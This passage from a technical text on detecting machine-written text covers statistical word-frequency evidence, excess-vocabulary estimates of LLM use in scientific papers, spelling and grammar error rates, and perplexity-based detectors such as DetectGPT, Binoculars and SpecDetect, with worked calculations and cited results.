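A text's length can easily affect its lexical diversity ratio more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. Massaro's material includes a 31,000-word "memoir" by ChatGPT with a ratio of 0.074, five times that of the eight-million-word human collection. An excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams* has a ratio of 0.151, about twice the memoir's.

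Studies disagree about the direction of the difference. Huang and colleagues found higher ratios in individual machine documents, while Miletić and Falk found lower diversity in polished passages by a related measure. Length explains part of this. Llama 3's rewrites of one set of forum posts averaged 106 words, against 133 for the originals, which would raise their ratio. But its rewrites of ANTIQUE were slightly longer than the originals and still had a higher ratio. A model may avoid repeating itself within a document and yet use the same vocabulary in every document.

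### What one word is worth

Suppose people use a certain word 0.1 times per 1,000 words and a model uses it once. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly two uses in a 1,000-word text is

- from the model, e^(−1) · 1² / 2 = 0.184
- from a person, e^(−0.1) · 0.1² / 2 = 0.0045

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 41 to 1 in favour of the model. If the word is absent, the probabilities are 0.368 for the model and 0.905 for a person, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of a person.

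If a text uses the word k times, the likelihood ratio of model to person is 10^k · e^(−0.9). Each additional use multiplies the ratio by ten, so a person who happens to like the word can quickly be mistaken for the model. The word's absence favors a person by only about 2.5 to 1 at this length, because the model itself leaves the word out of 37% of its texts.

Overdispersion weakens the evidence. If human rates vary between texts with a shape parameter of 0.5, as in the earlier example, a person's probability of two uses doubles to 0.0095 and the ratio drops to 19 to 1. If the model's rate also varies with the same shape, the ratio drops to 10 to 1.

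### Words that occur together

Analysts usually combine evidence from many words. If the words were independent within human writing and within machine writing, their likelihood ratios would multiply, so two words with ratios of 41 to 1 each would have a combined ratio of about 1,650 to 1.

Words with similar uses tend to occur together. Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall measured this in full-text papers and found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024, according to infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025).

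That rise doesn't by itself show how large an error multiplication would cause. Even if the two words were independent in machine text, they would be correlated in a mixed collection, because papers edited by a model would often contain both words and other papers would often contain neither. To combine the evidence from the two words correctly, an analyst has to measure how often they occur together in human texts and in machine texts separately.

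Suppose each of two words appears in 5% of human texts and 50% of machine texts, so finding either one favors machine authorship by 10 to 1. If the words occurred independently, finding both would favor it by 100 to 1. But some people like formal vocabulary, so suppose half of the human texts and 80% of the machine texts containing one word also contain the other. Both words then appear in 2.5% of human texts and 40% of machine texts, a ratio of 16 to 1. Once the analyst has found one word, finding the other multiplies the ratio by only 1.6.

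An analyst can reduce the problem by shrinking the combined odds, as Mosteller and Wallace did, or by training a classifier on whole texts so that it learns which words overlap. Another solution is to score each word given the words before it.

### From one document to a collection

Word rates are much more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written. Let h be the human rate of a word, m the model's rate and s the share of machine-written text. The rate o observed in the collection is a weighted average:

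o = (1 − s)·h + s·m

Solving for s gives

s = (o − h) / (m − h)

If a word appears 0.1 times per 1,000 words in human text, 1.0 times in the model's text and 0.19 times in the observed text, the model's share of the observed text is (0.19 − 0.1)/(1.0 − 0.1), or 10%.

In a collection of 10,000 texts of 1,000 words each, this estimate would have a standard error of only about 0.6 percentage points. Yet the word would be a poor guide to which texts the machine wrote. About 630 of the 1,000 machine texts and about 860 of the 9,000 human texts would contain it, so most accusations based on the word alone would be wrong.

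### Excess vocabulary

The formula requires the model's rate, which depends on which models people used and how they prompted them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided having to know this rate by estimating only a lower bound. They adapted the method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

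"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" covers 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, the share of abstracts containing it in 2024 was compared with the share expected from the 2021–2022 trend. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but it appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If human usage followed the old trend, a model must have processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

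Combining words raises the bound. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 less common marker words was 13.6 points above expectation. A list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular choice of words, although both estimates use the same two years to predict human usage.

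A change in research topics is unlikely to explain the shift in vocabulary. In 2021, 190 words exceeded the study's threshold for excess use, and almost all were content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words exceeded it, and 379 of them were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Some of this difference may come from editing, because native speakers may be better at noticing and removing words that models overuse. Kobak and colleagues stress that their method cannot identify which individual abstracts were written with a model's help.

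As a check, Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, also counted control words, which models have no known tendency to overuse. In 2024, the number of abstracts with a control word was 2.6% above projection, while the number with a word from one group of marker words was 77% above, a surplus of about 373,000 papers, or 6.2% of the year's total.

### Learning the model's rates from examples

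In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied peer reviews for artificial intelligence conferences. They used human reviews from 2018 to 2022 to estimate the probability that each adjective occurs in a human-written sentence. To estimate the probabilities for machine-written sentences, they gave a model the reviewing instructions and the papers and had it write reviews.

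For each sentence x in the new reviews, they calculated its probability P(x) under the human rates and Q(x) under the machine rates. They then chose the machine share α that made the whole collection most probable, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)]

The researchers calculated P and Q by multiplying the probabilities of individual adjectives, as if each adjective occurred independently of the others. That assumption could badly mislead someone judging a single document, but the researchers could test whether it mattered for a collection. They mixed human and machine reviews, with the machine share ranging from 0% to 25%, and their estimates of that share were within 2.4 percentage points of the true value.

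Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method to 1.12 million papers and preprints. To generate realistic machine text, they had a model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then expand the outlines into prose. The two studies estimated the share of sentences that a model had substantially modified:

| Texts | Before ChatGPT | Reviews from 2023–24, abstracts from September 2024 |
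|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS reviews | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL reviews | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP reviews | no data | 16.9% |
| Computer science abstracts | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering abstracts | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics abstracts | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Nature portfolio abstracts | 3.4% | 8.9% |

Estimates from before ChatGPT are essentially false positives, and they show how large an estimate must be to be meaningful. Reviews for Nature portfolio journals showed no significant rise. Having ChatGPT proofread human abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the estimates mostly reflect heavy rewriting. But the method also counted text as machine-written when a model had expanded a reviewer's outline into full prose, so an estimate can be high even if people supplied all the ideas.

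Authors seldom disclosed using a language model to write. The researchers read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found two that included such a disclosure.

### Estimates from 2026

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency understates LLM use. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their collection contained "these", against an expected 33%. This 17-point gap misses the abstracts that a model edited but that would have contained the word anyway.

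They corrected for this with the same mixture equation, applied to the share of documents that contain a word. The model's share m is unknown but can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible answer:

s ≥ (o − h) / (1 − h)

For "these", the lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The researchers then pooled enough marker words that almost every text edited by a model should contain at least one. That would put m close to 1, so they treated the bound as an estimate of the share itself.

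They applied the method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from PubMed Central:

| Share with signs of model use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The last figure means that 89% of papers showed signs of a model's help somewhere, possibly in only one edited paragraph. In random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. Kyle Siler's 2026 study of papers from four publishers put the share of papers at 57% for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider that estimate too low, because Siler's method assumes that human and machine rates of marker words don't overlap.

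In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance, which makes the high estimates plausible. The researchers also validated their method in a simulation, where it recovered the true share to within two percentage points. This is weaker support than it appears, because the simulation generated every word independently and kept human usage constant, so it couldn't test whether real human usage had changed.

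### What the estimates assume

All these methods assume that analysts know how people would have written without models. Holzwarth and colleagues extended a linear trend from 2018–2022 to the end of 2025, and acknowledge that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with each year. When the expected share of human-written papers containing a marker word is high, a small error in it can change the estimate of model use considerably. In their comparison of countries, 95% of all papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed list of markers. Their 68% estimate of model use implies that about 84% of papers would have contained one without models. If that figure were actually 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%.

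Human usage could drift for several reasons. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) lists a coincidental change in academic style, new instructions from journals, and authors imitating a style they have read elsewhere, which here would be the models' style. Authors who avoid words known as signs of model use would push the estimate down instead. The Korean study measures its errors by applying the method to abstracts from 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Any excess there must come from something other than models, such as a shift in topics or formatting. Although this check can reveal a faulty method, it can't detect changes in human usage after 2022.

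Methods that learn from generated text also require knowing how the model writes. In the worked example, the estimated share of 10% was based on the model using the word once per 1,000 words. If the models and prompts that authors actually used produced the word half as often, the same data would imply a share of 22.5%. If they produced it twice as often, the share would be under 5%.

Real estimates have differed by a similar factor. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that put the share at 35% and 18%, and they attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. *Beyond Via* (2026) addresses this by allowing for several models and prompts, each with its own word rates and unknown share. Each word then gives one equation with many unknowns, so the method needs many words. It still can't account for a model that the analyst left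 out.

The excess-vocabulary methods don't need model rates, but they need a list of words that models overuse. Holzwarth and colleagues took their list from abstracts published in 2024. If newer models stop overusing those words, as some have stopped overusing the em dash, the estimate will fall even if authors use models as much as before.

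## Spelling and grammar errors

An analyst can also count the mistakes in a text. A text's error distribution describes the number, type and location of its mistakes. Unlike letters and words, mistakes are something writers generally try to remove, often with software.

Some mistakes are keyboard slips. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "pisss", where the writer evidently pressed a key once too often. A writer who makes a slip usually spells the same word correctly elsewhere. Other misspellings happen because the writer doesn't know the correct spelling. Someone who thinks "definately" is correct will probably write it every time.

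Learners of a language also make characteristic grammatical mistakes. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) lists articles and other determiners, prepositions, verbs and spelling among the most common sources of error in learners' English, and reports that errors typically affect 10–20% of tokens.

Language models rarely misspell common words, because they don't type and usually produce a common word as a single token. Their errors are more often in the content. Ji and colleagues quote a ChatGPT-3.5 answer that white rice is cheaper than brown because it goes through more processing, although processing normally adds to the cost.

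*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared people and models on a test with invented words. Both sometimes gave "sungus" the irregular plural "sungi". Only people wrote "macumber" for "mucumbers", turned "fomputer" into "computer" or added a stray "yes".

The pattern of mistakes could be more informative than their number. A text with "definately" six times and a text with six different slips have the same count, but the first may reflect a single false belief about how a word is spelled. Someone who wants a machine text to look human can easily add six mistakes, but it is harder to choose kinds, positions and repetitions that fit one plausible writer.

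### Spelling mistakes per 100 words

In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) counted spelling mistakes in 1,085 pieces of relationship advice by people and 1,421 by GPT-4 and its variant GPT-4o. The human texts averaged 0.77 mistakes per 100 words (standard deviation 1.25), and the machine texts averaged 0.12 (standard deviation 0.26).

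Some of the people and some of the models had instructions to write text that readers would take for human:

| Instructions | Human mistakes per 100 words (standard deviation) | GPT-4 mistakes per 100 words (standard deviation) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.81 (1.41) | 0.15 (0.29) | 0.69 |
| Appear human | 0.72 (1.06) | 0.09 (0.23) | 0.73 |

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a feature separates texts from two sources. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen human text has a higher rate of mistakes than a randomly chosen machine text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was modest partly because many texts of both kinds had no mistakes, which produced ties. The texts were much easier to tell apart by how common their words were, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96.

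When told to appear human, GPT-4 wrote "hey" and "lol" but made even fewer spelling mistakes than under plain instructions. Human readers hardly used spelling as a clue. The correlation between a text's rate of mistakes and how human it seemed was 0.19 under plain instructions and 0.07 under instructions to appear human.

Error counts depend on the checker. Kleinberg and colleagues used hunspell, which looks up each word in a dictionary, so it can flag an unusual name and miss "form" where the writer meant "from". They checked each text against both British and American spelling and kept the larger count, so a correct "colour" could count as a mistake.

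### GECScore: measuring corrections

Wu, Zhan and colleagues, in a different paper also called *Who Wrote This?*, count grammar as well as spelling. Their detector, GECScore, has a language model correct a text and then measures how much the text changed. It works in five steps:

1. The analyst collects sample texts whose origin is known and adds the text in question.
2. A model, usually GPT-4o-mini, corrects the grammar of every text.
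3. A program compares each text with its corrected version. The preferred measure, ROUGE-2, is based on how many pairs of adjacent words the two versions share.
4. The analyst chooses the similarity threshold that best separates the human and machine samples.
5. If the similarity for the text in question is above the threshold, the detector labels it machine-written.

A 300-word text has 299 pairs of adjacent words, and replacing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks two of them. Five isolated replacements would leave about 97% of the pairs intact, and 20 would leave about 87%.

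Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the edits each text needed. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30, while machine texts needed 0 to 10, often close to none. They tested the detector on news articles and short stories of at least 300 words, comparing 500 human texts of each kind with 500 from each of five models. The average AUC was 0.980 for news and 0.992 for stories. On texts of around 100 words, the results depended more on the choice of similarity measure.

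These figures are far better than those for spelling alone. Longer texts and the inclusion of grammar probably explain part of the difference, but the corrector's preferences in phrasing also matter. The news articles came from the BBC, and edited articles of this length seem unlikely to regularly contain ten real errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to "correct" informal or unusual human phrasing and to leave machine phrasing alone.

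They consider this a secondary effect. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a smaller model trained for editing, the AUC fell only to 0.948 for news and 0.981 for stories. A method that asked ChatGPT to revise texts in general had lower AUCs, about 0.85 and 0.84. But a specialised corrector can also make optional changes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of errors from that of stylistic preferences.

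*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that, across three models, the rate of false corrections was 6–11% for spelling, 19–27% for missing determiners and 52–74% for missing adverbs. The number of spelling corrections is therefore fairly close to the number of mistakes, but added adverbs mostly reflect the corrector's preferences.

GECScore's threshold also gives equal weight to identifying machine texts and human texts correctly, so it would not suit a school that wanted very few false accusations.

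### What a flawless text shows

Suppose a 300-word text has no spelling mistakes. At the average rates that Kleinberg and colleagues found, a human text of that length would have 2.31 mistakes and a GPT-4 text 0.36. If every writer made mistakes at the average rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution and the probability of a flawless text would be

- from GPT-4, e^(−0.36) = 0.70
- from a person, e^(−2.31) = 0.10

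The likelihood ratio would be about 7 to 1 in favour of the model.

But the standard deviation for human texts was larger than the mean, so the counts are clearly overdispersed: many people make almost no mistakes and a few make a lot. A negative binomial distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the shape κ = μ²/(σ² − μ), and its probability of zero is (κ/(κ + μ))^κ. Scaling the reported standard deviations to 300 words gives 3.75 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. The probabilities of a flawless text are then

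- from GPT-4, with κ = 0.52, 0.76
- from a person, with κ = 0.45, 0.44

The ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. If the initial odds were even, a flawless text would raise the probability of machine authorship only from 50% to 63%.

This calculation applies the reported spread to texts of 300 words, although the texts in the study averaged about 195 words and rates usually vary less in longer texts. Estimating the shape at 195 words and then extending it to 300 also gives 1.7 to 1.

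The published AUCs suggest that the negative binomial calculation is more realistic than the Poisson one. For 195-word texts, the Poisson assumption predicts an AUC of about 0.82, and the negative binomial predicts about 0.68. The measured values were 0.69 and 0.73.

Neither Kleinberg and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested a model released after 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would add little to the evidence. Even a model that never made a spelling mistake would produce texts without spelling mistakes only 2.3 times as often as people do, because 44% of human texts would also have none.

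### People who make few mistakes

A careful writer who makes one mistake per 1,000 words has a 74% chance of producing a flawless 300-word text. GPT-4's chance is about the same, so the absence of mistakes is not evidence of which one wrote the text.

Professional editing has a similar effect. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a study in which people judged whether 300 articles were written by humans or models. Half were professionally proofread pieces from eight American publications. The majority vote of five readers with extensive experience using models for writing was right on all but one article. These readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, though the latter included comments on varied punctuation as well as mistakes. Readers with little such experience wrongly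 expected people to write more grammatically than models.

Spellcheckers make the absence of spelling mistakes weaker evidence of machine writing. If half of all people used one that removed every spelling mistake, the share of human texts with no mistakes would rise from 44% to 72%, and the ratio in favour of GPT-4 would drop from 1.7 to about 1.06, which is practically no evidence. Real spellcheckers miss wrong words that are correctly spelled, but dictionary-based counts miss them too.

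Dictation software also writes dictionary words, so a dictated text may contain no misspellings. It can still contain "their" for "there", which a grammar checker might catch. An analyst who knows that a text was dictated should look for wrong words that sound like the right ones, and ignore the lack of typing errors.

A language model asked to correct a text can change much more than the mistakes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and model revisions of the same essays and found that GPT-5-mini shifted word frequencies nearly three times as far as human revisers did. A model asked to tidy up an essay may therefore introduce its own vocabulary. Wu and colleagues excluded model-corrected human texts from their tests because such texts are not strictly human-written.

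Annotators in Ji and colleagues' study sorted 200 texts into human, machine and undecided. They left 94 undecided, including 15 written by people. One of the 94 was a ChatGPT-4 paragraph on whether sweating causes colds. The annotators noted that it had no spelling or grammatical errors, but did not take this as proof that a machine wrote it.

### Learners and requested mistakes

At an error rate of 10–20% of tokens, a learner's 300-token text would contain 30 to 60 errors, far more than a model normally makes. But a model can make mistakes when asked. Ji and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write as a beginner in English, and it produced "coking and reeding" for "cooking and reading", and "I very love my family".

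Models can imitate the influence of a particular first language. In *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model imitating a Polish beginner wrote "Translejt de following lajn". In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025), Gao, Wu and colleagues asked models to imitate learners from seven language backgrounds. The models' English showed many of the patterns seen in real learners, such as the effect of Japanese on tense agreement.

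Measurements on models from 2026 show that the imitation is still imperfect. Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write essays at the level of weak school students. They compared 247 of these with real essays, and with essays from a small model trained on student writing:

| Measure | Real weak essays | Claude Sonnet 4.6, on request | Small model trained on student essays |
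|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 |

Claude made nearly the same number of grammar errors as the students, so a test that counted only those would have missed the imitation. But Claude made 19 times as many capitalisation errors, and its sentences were much simpler. The trained model came close to the students' sentence structure but made too few mistakes. An examiner could catch both models by checking several features together, though this might stop working if someone trained a model to match all of them.

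Other studies also found gaps between the errors of simulated and real learners. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, scored models on how well their essays matched a particular learner's overall error rate and mix of error types. Prompted GPT-5.4 did worse than models trained on learners' essays. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports that its synthetic essays had the kinds of errors learners make, but generally too few of them. The shortfall was smaller at higher proficiency levels.

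Informality and error are separate features. When asked for informal prose, GPT-4 became more casual without making more spelling mistakes, so a count of mistakes would still tend to classify its texts as machine-written. A reader who takes a casual tone as a sign of human writing can be badly misled. One of the five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study relied on contractions and slang, and caught only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. When the researchers told the model to avoid known signs of machine writing, that reader caught none.

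### Which inference is weaker

Spelling mistakes are stronger evidence that a human wrote a text than their absence is that a machine did. Under the same negative binomial assumptions, 29% of 300-word human texts would have three or more spelling mistakes, compared with 2.7% of GPT-4 texts. Finding at least three would therefore favour a human author by about 11 to 1, while finding none would favour GPT-4 by only 1.7 to 1. The 11 to 1 ratio is less certain because it depends on how often GPT-4 produces texts with unusually many mistakes. Estimating the distribution's shape at 195 words raises that ratio to about 26 to 1.

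The 11 to 1 ratio assumes that nobody asked the model for mistakes. If one machine text in ten contained requested mistakes at the human rate, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1. If half did, it would fall to 1.8 to 1. That is still higher than the ratio for a flawless text, which falls to 1.06 to 1 when half of all people use a perfect spellchecker. If both habits were that common, neither mistakes nor their absence would be useful evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the text.

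Writers routinely use spellcheckers, but they plant mistakes only when they intend to mislead. A student accused of using a model has a strong reason to plant them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors could defeat GECScore. An examiner should therefore give little weight to clean spelling and check whether any mistakes are consistent with the writer's earlier work before treating them as a sign of a human author.

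## How predictable each word is in its context

Word counts don't record where each word appears. "Rises" is a fairly unusual word, but it is the obvious one after "The Sun Also", the start of a Hemingway title. A language model's token probabilities depend on context, so an analyst can run a finished text through a model and record how probable each token was where it appeared.

Scoring words in context also avoids counting the same evidence twice. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If "underscore" makes "pivotal" more likely, the probability of "pivotal" already reflects that.

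### Log-probability, rank and perplexity

The product of several hundred probabilities is extremely small, so analysts add logarithms instead. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of candidates, with the most probable first. Perplexity summarises a text of N tokens:

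perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives these values to five tokens that follow "At breakfast":

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.20 | −1.61 | 2 |
| drank | 0.10 | −2.30 | 3 |
| her | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1 |
| coffee | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 |
| black | 0.02 | −3.91 | 9 |

The log-probabilities add up to −9.43, an average of −1.89 per token, so the perplexity is e^1.89, or 6.6. A text in which every token was an even choice among 6.6 candidates would have the same perplexity. A single unusual word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. If the fifth token were a full stop with a probability of 0.30, the perplexity would be only 3.8.

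Machine text tends to have low perplexity partly because of how the software draws tokens. Suppose a model's probabilities matched human usage perfectly, but the software drew only from a shortlist holding 95% of the probability at each step. A person's 300-token text would contain about 15 tokens from outside the shortlist, while the machine's would contain none. The chance that a person's text would also contain none is 0.95^300, or about 1 in 5 million. But a tester would see such a clear difference only with the same model, prompt and shortlist rule that the machine used.

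### From GLTR to Binoculars

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a tool that applies three tests at each word of a text:

- the word's probability, p(word | context)
- the word's rank
- the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every candidate w

The tool colours a word green if it is among the model's top 10 predictions, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Human text contains more red and purple words than machine text. On 300 articles, the share of words in each colour band separated human from machine text with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts.

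Thirty-five students judged five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who always answered "machine" would have scored 60%.

GLTR's values depend heavily on the subject, because even a predictable writer needs unexpected words for an unusual topic. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each text with altered versions of itself. A second model replaces about 15% of the words, two at a time, and does this 100 times. For a text x and its altered versions x̃, the score is

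d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

divided by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities. The idea is that machine text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change lowers it. Changes to human text can raise or lower it. The score approximates the curvature of the probability surface, meaning how sharply it falls away around the text.

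DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. On Wikipedia-style passages from the same model, it reached only 0.79. It was also slow, because the model had to score 100 altered versions of every text.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoided the rewriting. When a model reads a text once, it produces a full list of probabilities at every position, so the alternatives to each token are already available. The score becomes

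d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the total log-probability to expect if a model had drawn a new token at each position, and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose one position has three candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected log-probability is −1.03. The likeliest token has −0.69, which is 0.34 above expectation, and the least likely has −1.61, which is 0.58 below. The method adds up these differences over the whole text. The detector that served as the example of building a test at the start has the same form.

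On one set of news texts, the change cut computing time from 22 hours to four minutes. The average AUC rose from 0.955 to 0.989 for five open models, and from 0.72 to 0.93 for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Bao and colleagues couldn't access the probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they scored those models' texts with smaller open models.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the very low false positive rates that accusations require. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, aimed for a rate of 0.01%, with a single threshold for text from any model. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related models, M₁ and M₂, and divides one average by another:

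B = [−(1/N) · Σ log p₁(token)] / [−(1/N) · Σ Σ p₁(v) log p₂(v)]

The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under M₁. In the denominator, the inner sum runs over every candidate token v at a position and gives the average negative log-probability that M₂ assigns to tokens drawn from M₁. This average is a baseline for how predictable machine text would be at that point.

Hans and colleagues use an example to show why a baseline is needed. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, a combination that looks bizarre to a tester who can't see the request. The answer's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a plain perplexity test would have attributed it to a person. But the baseline was also high, at about 3.0, so the ratio was 0.73. Human texts average a ratio of around 1, and Binoculars labels anything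 below 0.901 machine-written. It detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at the target false positive rate.

### Hidden prompts, unknown models and memorised text

A baseline reduces the problem of the hidden prompt but doesn't remove it. Fraser and colleagues note that people who use detectors often don't know the prompt, the model or the sampling settings. With the wrong prompt, or none, the tester's probabilities differ from those the software used to draw the tokens. How much this affects detection varies. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate, Binoculars missed only about 1% more of its texts. Gehrmann and colleagues had the impression that a prompt's influence faded fairly quickly as the text went on, but did not measure it.

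A tester who doesn't have the model that wrote a text must score it with a different model. This often works, presumably because models learn from much of the same material. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC on the five open models fell only from 0.989 to 0.968 when other models did the scoring.

Testers often have only partial access to closed models. Some companies' software returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If these were 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, the rest of the vocabulary would share the remaining 0.28 in unknown proportions. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities so that methods such as Fast-DetectGPT can use these models. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) report in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that Anthropic's interface for Claude returns no probabilities. A tester can still estimate them by sampling the next token repeatedly. In most of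 the paper's experiments, 1,000 samples per position worked nearly as well as exact probabilities, but a 300-token text would then need 300,000 samples.

Memorised text is a harder problem. The United States Constitution appears so often in training data that models can largely recite it. Its Binoculars score is 0.76, almost as low as that of GPT-4's capybara text. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written.

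They argue that this is consistent behaviour for a detector of machine text, because a model could easily produce the Constitution. That fairly describes what the score measures, and such a result might help someone looking for plagiarism, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text. We know that people wrote the Constitution, whatever its score, because it dates from 1787. A standard contract clause or a safety notice may be predictable for similar reasons, but an examiner has no such date to rule out a machine. Searching for the wording elsewhere and removing quotations before the test would catch some of these cases.

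### Fluctuations and shuffled sentences

More recent methods look beyond average predictability. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpecDetect*, treat a text's log-probabilities as a signal, like a sound wave. They subtract the average and apply a Fourier transform, which splits the signal into slow and fast fluctuations. For a text of n tokens, the score is the total energy,

E = Σ |X_k|², for k from 0 to n/2

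where X_k is the strength of the fluctuation at frequency k. Human texts have more energy because their log-probabilities swing more widely.

The frequencies themselves add little. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, E is approximately n²/2 times the variance of the log-probabilities, so rearranging them would barely change it. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that measures of how fast the log-probabilities fluctuate overlapped heavily between human and machine texts. If the variance stays the same, doubling a text's length quadruples E, so a fixed threshold suits only one length. A second version, SpecDetect++, compares a text with resampled versions of itself, which should largely correct for length.

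The table shows AUCs when a different model from the one that wrote the texts did the scoring:

| Model that wrote the texts | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | SpecDetect++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
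| Average of all 12 models | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

SpecDetect++ improves on Fast-DetectGPT most for older open models. For Qwen3-8B and Claude 3, the plain average is already almost enough. Newer models are not consistently harder to detect. Phi-4 is much harder than Claude 3, but Qwen3-8B is among the newest models in the table. None of the 12 models dates from 2026.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, measure how much a text's perplexity changes when its sentences are out of order. They expect shuffling to disrupt machine text more, because its sentences follow one another more predictably. Their detector works in four steps:

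1. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence.
2. A small model calculates the perplexity of the original and the shuffled version.
3. The detector combines the two perplexities in up to five ways: their sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change.
4. For each combination, it checks whether the value is more typical of human or machine texts of the same type, and the majority decides.

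The votes are not fully independent, because ratio, log-ratio and percentage change are the same quantity on different scales and should nearly always agree. The fourth step needs samples of human and machine writing of the right type, even though La Cava and Tagarelli call the method training-free.

They tested it on RAID, the benchmark from 2024, using texts by 11 models:

| Type of text | Missed by Luminol-AIDetect | Missed by Binoculars | Missed by Fast-DetectGPT |
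|---|---|---|---|
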